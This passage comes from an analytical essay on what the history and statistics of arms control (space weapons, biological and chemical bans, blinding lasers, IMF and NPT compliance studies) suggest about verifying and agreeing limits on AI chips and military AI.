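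By contrast, space weapons became harder to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft. The Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections, because in 1967 American officials were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from one carrying a bomb. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to approach and dock with satellites, which is useful both for repairing them and for wrecking them. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

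The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles. This counts against the usual explanation, that relations between the superpowers had soured. Comparing the talks with SALT II is unusually informative because the governments were the same and the political climate was nearly the same.

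The documents also support Vaynman and Volpe. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of satellites could "create an unacceptable risk", but it would have had reason to say this publicly even if it simply didn't want a ban. The records of President Carter's government are more convincing because it did want a ban, and its senior officials agreed privately in 1977 that verifying one would be extremely difficult.

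Scharre and Lamberth's table lists anti-satellite weapons as a success, now under threat, because the superpowers refrained from deploying them in the 1970s and 1980s even though they had no formal agreement. Vaynman and Volpe count three failed negotiations in the same years. These descriptions can both be true, since the first concerns behaviour and the second concerns signed agreements. But someone who took "success" from one source and "failure" from the other, without checking how each defined the term, could support almost any conclusion about controlling weapons in space.

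The dead zone has only five members, and some of them provide little evidence about negotiations. Drones had been there for only 14 years when the data ended in 2020. Long-range rockets appeared in 1944, and states did not agree to limit them until the 1970s, so drones may have been classified too early. It is also unclear whether any state badly wanted to limit its rivals' lorries.

The scoring may not be fully independent of the outcome. Researchers using the code book have to judge, among other things, whether people at the time worried about telling military from civilian uses. Governments that negotiate and fail tend to leave documents that record many such worries, which could lead researchers to score a technology closer to the dead zone.

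Vaynman and Volpe's treatment of chemicals is also open to doubt. They describe both chemical and biological agents as weapons for a few specialised units, with related civilian technology used throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as narrow, because of its small military role, and biotechnology since 1953 as wide. If they had judged chemicals by their civilian uses, two of the six cases in the dead zone would have agreements. One of those agreements, the Chemical Weapons Convention, has inspectors, although industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. An inspected treaty may therefore still be possible for a technology that is used throughout civilian industry and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so long as its military role stays small.

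### What the exclusions mean for AI chips

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe apply their theory to it and expect "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors could not tell military AI from civilian AI without examining its inner workings, which states would refuse to reveal because so many other systems use the same methods. They suggest that states might do better to agree on rules of behaviour than on limits to what each may possess. They acknowledge that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This makes such rules poorly suited to preventing a single catastrophe.

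Many proposals for AI treaties, including the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would regulate computing power but not software. Vaynman and Volpe, however, excluded semiconductors from their dataset because they are components, and high-performance computers because they are a means of production. In a quick illustrative coding, they score both technologies as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, which would place both in the dead zone.

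Vaynman and Volpe sensibly leave out such technologies on the grounds that states have never agreed to, or even seriously considered, limits on them, mainly because there was little to gain. Adding a dozen of these to the dead zone would have made the theory look much stronger, just as adding 60 harmless gadgets made early warnings look effective in the invented example. Excluding them therefore makes the result more believable.

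States have never attempted mutual limits on chips, so the record doesn't show what happens when they want them. Semiconductors should therefore count as neither a success nor a failure of arms control. If governments come to fear advanced AI enough to want mutual limits, the reason for excluding chips will no longer hold, but there will still be no past attempts to learn from.

The one partial exception is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers some electronics and computers. Vaynman and Volpe elsewhere count export control regimes as arms control. Such controls are a precedent for keeping chips from outsiders, but they don't show that the members would accept limits on their own chips.

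The exclusion of production technology is also less strict than it sounds. Vaynman and Volpe's nuclear case is about plants that make the material for bombs but can also make reactor fuel. They treat the plants as part of the weapon because nuclear weapons depend on them. Similar reasoning could apply to the clusters of chips that train the largest AI models.

Supporters of limits on computing power can argue that large computing clusters are easier to control than individual chips. A chip fits in a pocket, but a large cluster is easy to find because it needs a big building, heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity. However, clusters have poor distinguishability, meaning that it is hard to tell military use from civilian use. Military and civilian developers can use the same chips, and an operator can switch from one purpose to the other by running different software.

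A treaty could avoid the problem by limiting all large training runs, whoever carries them out. Inspectors would then need to know how much computing a site was doing, and its purpose would matter much less. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s likewise set limits on tonnage that governments could check through their own intelligence services. But those treaties did not limit merchant fleets, while a limit on training would also restrict civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe assume that states don't want to give up valuable civilian uses. To agree to such a treaty, governments would have to fear the technology enough to accept that loss.

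Disclosure would also remain a problem, because a large data centre may serve many customers and an inspector inside it could learn things unrelated to the treaty. Checks confined to chip counts or electricity use would reveal less, but would also make it easier to hide what the chips were doing. How much inspectors need to see is partly a technical question, which can't be settled by studying the history of other weapons.

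### Oversight in 128 agreements

Researchers have also counted how often agreements include monitoring at all. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 during a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. They sorted the agreements by whether an independent body checks compliance, states report on themselves, the parties merely consult, or there is no oversight of any kind. Nearly 40% fell into the last group. (Their heading applies the figure to "all regulated weapons", but they counted agreements, and one weapon can have several.)

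They also found that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. They conclude from this that verification requires a period when rivals trust each other and are also highly vulnerable to each other. They think military AI may be approaching a comparable opportunity, before armed forces come to depend on it.

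Testing this claim about timing requires cases in which states failed to reach an agreement, but the database contains only agreements that states concluded. Other histories offer some possible cases. In 1964, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers were acutely vulnerable to each other, yet the missile freeze failed over inspections. Vulnerability is evidently not enough to produce an agreement. A lack of trust may explain the failure, but researchers can test that explanation only if they measure trust by something other than the signing of agreements.

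In a second description of the right moment, Wan and colleagues say that the most durable verification arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. That fits poorly with SALT, which they include in the great age of independent inspection. Scharre and Lamberth note that the parties to SALT relied on their own means of verification, such as satellites. The talks also became easier once Washington stopped asking for inspections.

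Many of the 17 agreements of the 1990s came out of the end of the Cold War, so they are closer to one observation than to 17. The later drop in new agreements may reflect a loss of political trust, or states may already have covered the weapons that were easiest to verify. A count of new agreements can't distinguish between these explanations, and it leaves out older inspection systems that still operate, such as those for nuclear energy and chemical weapons.

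We also can't tell whether verification makes agreements more durable by comparing how long agreements with and without it have lasted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had intrusive inspections and collapsed, while the Seabed Treaty has no inspection system of its own and is still in force. States ask for inspections when the temptation to cheat is strong, so the hardest cases get the most monitoring. A simple comparison could therefore make inspections look useless or even harmful.

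For autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, Wan and colleagues recommend the method that produced the cluster munitions treaty. A coalition of willing states agreed on a goal and a deadline, allowed voting so that no single country could block the result, and invited campaign groups. Wan and colleagues report that 111 states signed, though the United States, Russia and China did not. One success is weak evidence that the method works. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons came from a similar process, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. Both treaties show that a determined majority can write rules without the great powers, but neither is an encouraging precedent if the aim is to restrain the countries most likely to build the weapon.

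On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. In a table like Scharre and Lamberth's, this effort would be a new row with an unknown outcome. If the experts produce nothing, later counts should still include it as a failure, as Scharre and Lamberth did for a submarine ban that states discussed in the 1920s but never ratified.

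## Archival studies of why three weapons bans held or failed

Scharre and Lamberth count the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite some violations, and they think the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked remarkably well. But government papers, testimony and the order of events often point to other causes for the restraint their table records.

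### The end of the American biological weapons programme

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. By then the American stocks were gone. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, dates their destruction to 1971 and 1972. The convention therefore can't have caused Nixon's decision, though it may have made the decision harder for later presidents to reverse.

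Nixon acted after a six-month National Security Council review concluded that biological weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage, which makes it look as if the country gave up little. However, *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the subject in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a mass scale. It suggests that officials feared poor countries would acquire a cheap rival to the atomic bomb, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that the weapons weren't worth having. If so, he would have played down their usefulness in public whatever he believed.

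The internal review is better evidence than the public statements, because officials had less reason to mislead one another. Both accounts can also be right, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could consider biological weapons deadly and still not need them.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union began its biological weapons programme in 1928, the same year it ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The protocol banned only the use of gas and germ weapons, and according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Moscow read it as a promise not to use them first.

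The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was meant to end biological weapons. Britain's draft included inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that together could begin making thousands of tons of biological weapons within a year of an order. Kerr's *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* describes how officials disguised the work as civilian medical research and gave international inspectors staged tours.

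The Soviet biological weapons programme kept growing after 1972. If the Biological Weapons Convention had restrained the Soviet Union, the programme should have shrunk or at least stopped growing, so the claim of restraint fails a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible. The convention had no inspectors, so this case is weak evidence about how an inspected ban would have fared.

American deception is another possible cause of the expansion. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. In a history quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that the false reports may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision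 to violate the convention on a massive scale. Both statements could be true if the reports led to more anthrax work within a programme that would have grown anyway.

Leitenberg relies on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the American messages. The interviews are stronger evidence, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, about fifteen years after the decision, and we would expect them to leave out the messages in either case.

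### How the violation came to light

In April and May 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military site called Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts suspected a leak of spores, partly because satellite pictures from that spring showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects declassified files that show how long the argument lasted.

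The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical because most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but the accusation proved unsubstantiated. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

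That October the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied it existed, although Politburo papers prove he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the violation in 1992, and Meselson led a team to the city that summer.

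The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes Meselson calling this "definitive proof".

"The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" showed almost definitively that the anthrax came from a military laboratory, since contaminated meat would hardly have killed people in a line downwind of it. But the paper didn't prove that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram had escaped, which could have come from defensive research the convention allowed. American weapons experts thought the release must have involved pounds. The evidence of a violation came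 from the defectors, Yeltsin's admission and the Politburo papers.

A scholar scoring the convention would have reached different verdicts at different dates.

| Date of scoring | What the public could know | Reasonable verdict on Soviet compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The convention had been in force for three years with no proven breach | Complying |
| 1980 | Émigrés reported an anthrax leak, and Moscow denied it | Disputed |
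| Early 1989 | An independent expert found the Soviet explanation plausible | Disputed, perhaps complying |
| 1992 | The Russian president admitted the programme | Violating since 1975 |

Secret programmes generally make treaties look better than they are while the records stay closed. Suppose that a share *v* of a treaty's members cheat in secret from the start, and that each cheat faces a chance *p* of exposure every year. After *t* years the treaty will appear to have this rate of compliance:

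apparent compliance = 1 − v × [1 − (1 − p)^t]

Suppose 10% of a treaty's members cheat and each has a 5% chance of being exposed each year. True compliance is 90%, but it appears to be about 98% after five years and 94% after 17 years, the time between the convention taking effect and Yeltsin's admission. Young treaties therefore tend to look better than old ones. Treaties with good inspectors can also look worse than treaties with none, because inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden.

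False accusations create the opposite error, as "yellow rain" did, so we can't treat every accused state as a violator. But states that cheat work hard to hide it, while most states that comply are willing to prove it. Even in the Soviet case, when Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and he could not say whether or when the programme had ended.

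### Why armies did not use gas in the Second World War

Poison gas allows a comparison that the biological case does not, because similar bans on gas preceded opposite outcomes. In 1899, governments signed a declaration at The Hague renouncing projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the enemy's trenches. Cylinders were arguably not projectiles, but both sides were soon firing gas shells as well.

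The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas again in 1925. It had no inspectors, and many members reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it. Yet the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War used almost no gas on the battlefield, even though they had large stocks of it.

Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. The best documentary evidence for their view comes from July 1944, when Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany and called it absurd to bring morality into the question. The chiefs advised against it because they thought gas would not be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate, including against British cities. Their advice is nearly conclusive evidence of the reasons for that one decision, because they wrote in private and had no need to invent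 a respectable motive.

The German evidence is weaker. Germany had tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed. The chemist Otto Ambros recalled after the war that he had told Hitler the Allies could probably make it too. They couldn't, but if Hitler believed him, fear of retaliation would explain why he didn't use it. But Ambros was a war crimes defendant and had a motive to say he had argued for restraint.

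Comparing several episodes shows how far the retaliation theory reaches.

| Episode | Did the attacker use gas? | Could the other side reply in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Ypres, 1915 | Yes | Not at first |
| Western Front, 1916–18 | Yes | Yes |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No |
| Japan in China, from 1937 | Yes | Hardly |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | No | Yes |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | No | Hardly |

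The theory fits four of the six rows. On the Western Front, both sides could retaliate and both used gas anyway, so the threat of retaliation may prevent first use but not end an exchange that has begun. In the Pacific, General George Marshall suggested in May 1945 that gas might save American lives against dug-in Japanese troops. Japan had little ability to retaliate, but the United States never used gas. This is a weak counterexample because the war ended less than three months after Marshall's suggestion.

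In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro uses military culture to explain why limits on gas held in the Second World War while limits on submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities collapsed. Britain and Germany could both bomb each other's cities, so fear of retaliation was not enough to produce restraint. Legro argues that armed forces pushed for the methods they had built themselves around. Britain's air force believed in bombing and Germany's navy in submarine raids on trade, while both armies saw gas as a nuisance in a war of movement.

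His comparison is valuable because it includes bans that failed and holds the war and the countries constant. Its most important evidence is prewar doctrine, training and spending. But culture did not always determine what an army was willing to do. In the summer of 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed, which suggests that a desperate army may turn to a weapon it dislikes.

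In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price gives the bans more credit. He argues that governments came to regard gas as uncivilised, and that the 1899 declaration helped set it apart before anyone had used it in modern war. On this view, a ban that failed in 1915 still contributed to restraint a generation later. Churchill's papers offer some support. After reading his chiefs' advice, he complained that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", so he expected moral opposition though he did not share it.

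Price thinks the taboo mainly protected nations that regarded one another as civilised, which would explain why Italy used gas on Ethiopians. But Ethiopia also could not retaliate, so the case can't show whether the taboo or fear of retaliation explains restraint. Germany's restraint on the battlefield counts against a simple moral account, because a government that murdered millions of people in gas chambers was not held back by revulsion.

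The documents most directly support fear of retaliation as the reason gas was not used, at least for Britain. The armies' lack of enthusiasm for gas helps explain why the two sides bombed each other but did not use it. The protocol's influence on these decisions is harder to find, but it may have helped by supplying a rule, "no gas", so simple that each side could tell at once whether the other had broken it.

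### What armies gave up when they banned blinding lasers

Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had made them a standard weapon. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the agreement as proof that states can prohibit a weapon in advance.

Armies did have some interest in blinding lasers. They had used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide bombs, and a laser strong enough to disable a tank's sights could also blind its crew. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight. The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser for use against optical sights, but the Pentagon cancelled it that autumn.

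The timing suggests that the ban, or the campaign for it, may have stopped some programmes, though only the cancellation papers could confirm this. But blinding lasers need a clear line of sight to their targets, and armies have many other ways to put enemy soldiers out of action, so most armies might have chosen not to adopt them even without a treaty.

The negotiations show which uses of lasers governments wanted to keep. France and Germany proposed prohibiting blinding as a method of war. The United States, which had at first opposed any ban, and Britain would accept only a ban on lasers designed to blind permanently. Negotiators chose the American version in a closed meeting. Armies may still use lasers to aim, guide weapons and destroy optical equipment, and the ban does not cover accidental blinding from these uses.

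Three decades without blinding lasers on the battlefield are therefore weak evidence that the ban caused restraint, and better evidence that governments will give up a narrow, widely dreaded use of a technology if they can keep its other uses.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

In 2020, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer examined whether the campaign against autonomous weapons could repeat earlier successes. They compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, looking at how each campaign described the problem, whom it mobilised and where governments negotiated.

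The researchers found that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied earlier campaigns too closely. Some methods, such as educating diplomats and building coalitions, carried over well, but the main argument did not. Campaigners against landmines could say that mines can't tell a soldier from a child. Campaigners against autonomous weapons said much the same about machines, but better technology might make that objection obsolete.

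Autonomy is also a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, rather than a type of weapon. A fully autonomous drone may look exactly like one with a human operator. Autonomy also doesn't leave a characteristic injury, like a lost limb or blindness, that photographs could make notorious. Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners argue from human dignity and ask for a rule requiring human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also wanted governments to try majority voting within the existing UN forum, since only 30 states then supported a ban and no influential government was leading the effort.

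Rosert and Sauer chose two successful campaigns, partly because people often invoke them. They acknowledge that their method can't show how important each ingredient was or which combination would be enough for success. By Dion's arithmetic, someone who is 50% sure that an ingredient is necessary should become only 80% sure after finding it in two successes. One of the two successes, the landmine treaty, has also weakened since they wrote, because five states bordering Russia have left it.

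The history of these bans includes some failures that could serve as negative cases. In the 1970s diplomats discussed blinding lasers as one of several "future weapons", but the lasers seemed less urgent than napalm, which was already in use. A ban came only in a later decade, after the technology had advanced and the Red Cross had held four expert meetings on the injuries. This contrast supports the advice to avoid sounding futuristic better than the two successes do. It also suggests that campaigns against weapons that hardly exist are at a disadvantage, which makes the laser ban less typical than its admirers assume.

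### Choosing among historians

All these judgements depend on which historians one reads. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warns that social scientists treat historians' books as a neutral store of facts, although the books disagree and rest on their own theories. Researchers are drawn to the accounts that match what they already expect. The accounts they use are then a biased sample, even if they chose their cases fairly.

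Writers who believe in deterrence can cite Churchill's chiefs of staff to explain why gas was not used, while those who believe in norms can cite Price, and both sources are respectable. Similarly, a writer in early 1989 could have defended the Biological Weapons Convention by citing Meselson and leaving out the CIA.

Several accounts can also rest on a single source. Leitenberg's testimony, the Bangor Daily News report and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* all draw on the 2012 history that Leitenberg wrote with Zilinskas. A footnote listing all three would look like agreement among independent sources. Yeltsin's admission is a separate source, but it confirms only that the programme existed, not the date of the decision to expand it.

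Lustick proposes several remedies. Researchers can say which school of historians they follow, treat disagreement among historians as something to explain, or rely on claims that historians of different outlooks accept. If they prefer one account, they should say why.

*Feet of Clay?* (Møller 2020) turns this advice into checks that a reviewer can apply quickly. The reviewer asks whether the evidence comes mainly from historians, whether their work is reasonably recent, whether the author discusses rival interpretations, and whether page numbers let readers look up each claim. Møller doesn't think journals should simply send such papers to historians, who might object to any generalisation. *The Ulysses Principle* (Møller and Skaaning 2021) adds that the historians should mean the same thing by a concept as the researcher who borrows it. This matters for gas because "compliance" with the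 Geneva Protocol meant not using it, while compliance with later bans means not having it.

The rules can conflict, since the newest account may define its terms differently. In Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited*, Møller admits that he finds his own advice hard to follow. He suspects this is because journals and readers reward clear findings over honest doubt. People who write about AI policy have even stronger incentives to tell a simple story, and reviewers seldom check their history.

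### What the three bans support for AI

The Biological Weapons Convention is good evidence that a state can sign a ban while expanding the banned work, if the work looks like ordinary science and nobody inspects it. AI research meets both conditions more fully than microbiology did. The American renunciation of biological weapons supports a more hopeful lesson, that a leading power may give up a dangerous technology alone. That lesson applies where the power has a substitute, as the United States had in its nuclear weapons. A company or government that sees advanced AI as the source of its lead has no such substitute.

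The history of gas shows that bitter enemies can keep to a simple limit without trusting each other, but Germany and Britain limited only the use of gas. They went on making it throughout the war, so the case doesn't support a ban on building something. The limit also depended on each side being able to notice an attack immediately and survive to answer it. Those conditions might hold for some military uses of AI, such as attacks by swarms of drones, but not for a covert cyberattack that nobody could trace or a system powerful enough to prevent any reply. And if the danger lies in creating a system that its makers can't control, a promise not to use it first would not prevent that danger.

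The laser ban is a reasonable precedent for prohibiting specific uses of AI before armies depend on them, provided that the prohibited use is clearly defined and governments give up little by forgoing it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment resembles the laser ban because neither government seemed eager to hand the decision to a machine, and both remained free to use AI elsewhere in their armed forces. A ban on training more capable AI models would require them to give up the technology itself, which no government did with lasers.

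## Statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour

Archives can show why one government held back, but not how much treaties change what governments do in general. To measure that, researchers compare a treaty's members with non-members, or compare the same states before and after they joined. Members often behave better, but states that would have behaved well anyway also tend to be the ones that join, a problem called self-selection. A landlocked country that signs a ban on submarines, for example, would have had little reason to build them without the treaty.

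By the early 1990s several legal scholars and political scientists had noticed that states keep most of their treaties, although hardly anybody punishes them for breaking one. They advised governments to treat violations as problems to solve together, with technical help and better information. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but not the advice. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

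### Easy treaties and deep ones

To compare treaties fairly, a researcher has to know how hard each one is to comply with. Downs and colleagues propose measuring this by a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant, already plans to cut that to 70, and signs a treaty that requires 65. It can announce a cut of 35 tonnes, but the treaty's depth is only 5 tonnes.

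Deep treaties are harder to sustain, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. A treaty holds only if

gain from cheating now ≤ loss from the punishment that follows

In one illustration, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that lowers the tariffs by 5% will hold if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so only the general pattern matters.

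Arms control offers some support for the view that states comply more with treaties that demand little of them. Scharre and Lamberth count the SALT agreements as successes, and the parties did comply with them. But the 1972 agreement froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 demanded much more, and its members cheated more. It set a limit of 33,000 tons for aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

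Enforcement of trade agreements became stronger as governments made deeper commitments. Governments used sanctions only once under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When they agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

The missile treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts with little provision for punishment, but it is hard to tell how much they changed behaviour, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and nobody knows what it would have built otherwise. Downs and colleagues also chose their own examples, and measuring a treaty's depth always requires a guess about what would have happened without it. They show convincingly that a high rate of compliance can mislead, but it is less certain how much enforcement a deep treaty needs.

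### The dispute over an IMF obligation

Political scientists have tested for self-selection most thoroughly on Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Governments that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict access to foreign currency for ordinary payments abroad, such as a bill for imports or interest on a loan. Each member decides whether and when to accept, and can't later withdraw. The IMF seldom punishes violations.

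Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries for an average of about 20 years each. She used logistic regression to estimate how several factors together affected the chance that a country had restrictions in a given year. The factors included swings in import and export prices, the balance of payments, economic growth, IMF loans and the time since the last restriction. For two countries alike in these respects, she estimated an 87% chance of restrictions without the commitment and a 69% chance with it. The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

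Simmons explains this by reputation. A government that has publicly promised to keep its currency available will frighten investors if it breaks the promise, so it tries harder to comply during the first fragile years. She knew that countries did not accept Article VIII at random, but she did not correct for this separately, partly because her economic variables seemed likely to capture the reasons they accepted.

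von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at what the countries did before they signed. In roughly the last four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF's own practice helps to explain the fall, because it usually urged a country to remove restrictions first and to sign afterwards. von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. A difference in health between the two groups may have been there all along.

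Regression can adjust for differences that somebody has measured, but not for a finance minister's private belief in open markets. von Stein therefore used a selection model, which estimates the decision to sign and the decision to restrict together. In simplified form:

tendency to sign = measured reasons to sign + u

tendency to restrict = measured reasons to restrict + e

The terms u and e stand for all the unmeasured influences on signing and on restricting, respectively. If the two are uncorrelated, they do not bias an ordinary regression. But if the minister's beliefs make a country both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict, u and e are negatively correlated, and the regression's estimate of the treaty's effect includes the effect of those beliefs.

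The model estimates this correlation from decisions that countries' measured circumstances don't predict. For example, some countries sign even though their circumstances made it unlikely. If those countries also restrict less than predicted, something unmeasured probably influenced both decisions, and the model removes its estimated effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation for signers was −0.53. For non-signers it was −0.34, but that figure was too uncertain to rule out zero.

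After this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Becoming a signatory takes enough effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply, so investors can learn about a government's intentions from its signature even if signing doesn't bind it.

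### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government may sign because it means to comply, then face a crisis ten years later that makes it want to break its promise. They also thought the treaty might cause reforms made before signing, if governments were preparing for a commitment they expected to make.

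Their statistical objections were more damaging. A selection model assumes a particular distribution for the unmeasured factors, and nobody can check that assumption directly. The model is more reliable when it includes a variable that affects restrictions only through signing, and Simmons and Hopkins found no good argument that von Stein had one. Her equation for signing also included a marker for the years after a country had signed. That marker predicted signing perfectly, and when a variable does this, the method has no correct estimate. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

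Simmons and Hopkins then changed one part of the analysis at a time. Much of the drop from 27 points to 13 came from how von Stein had adjusted for the time since a country's last restriction. With her adjustment, the original model gave 12.4 points for countries one year past their last restriction, and the selection model gave 12.9. When they removed the correction for self-selection by setting the correlations to zero, but kept the rest of her model, the estimate rose only to 16.4.

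Simmons and Hopkins themselves used matching, which pairs each signer with a similar country that didn't sign. They followed 66 signers for six years each: four before signing, the year of signing and the year after. The possible matches were 1,634 other six-year periods. Most were too different to use, because their average estimated chance of including a signature was 2%, compared with 43% for the real signers. Simmons and Hopkins required both members of each pair to have had restrictions for the same number of years beforehand and to have a similar estimated chance of signing. They also checked that the two groups showed similar signs of political will to open the economy, such as freedom to move capital and membership of the world trade agreement.

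Signers were 17.7 percentage points less likely to restrict in the year they signed and 24.2 points less likely in the year after (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

| Comparison | What it adjusts for | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| All signers against all non-signers | Nothing | 50 points (26% against 76%) |
| Simmons, typical case | Measured economic conditions | 18 points |
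| Simmons, at its peak | The same | 27 points |
| von Stein | Measured conditions and an estimate of unmeasured ones | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Measured conditions, including signs of political will | 24 points in the year after signing |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing, since some count from the last restriction and one counts from the signature. Still, when researchers try to compare similar countries, at least half of the raw difference between signers and non-signers in any given year disappears. The exception is the most favourable moment in Simmons's estimates, when slightly less than half disappears.

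The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The interval around the matching estimate includes 13 points, and neither side found much long-run effect. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching assumes no important unmeasured differences remain. It also could pair only 42 to 47 of the 66 signers. In one matched sample, 66% of the future signers still had restrictions the year before they signed, so that sample seems to leave out many of the countries that reformed before signing, which are the ones von Stein's argument is about.

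The IMF generally refused to let countries sign Article VIII while they had restrictions, so part of the improvement in the year of signing may come from this rule rather than from fear of breaking a promise. Article VIII probably helped some hesitant governments comply for a year or two, but most of its members' compliance probably had other causes. Simmons herself later called the available corrections for self-selection "highly imperfect".

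### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The case for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty usually starts from a 1960s forecast, recalled by Scheinman (2021), that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons. Only nine have them today. Scheinman attributes this to several causes, including the rules against proliferation, cooperation between the major powers and American promises to defend allies. In popular versions of the argument, the treaty often gets most of the credit.

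The gap between forecast and outcome can't measure the treaty's effect, because the forecast may have been wrong. Crediting the treaty with the whole gap of 11 to 16 states assumes that all of them would have gone ahead without it.

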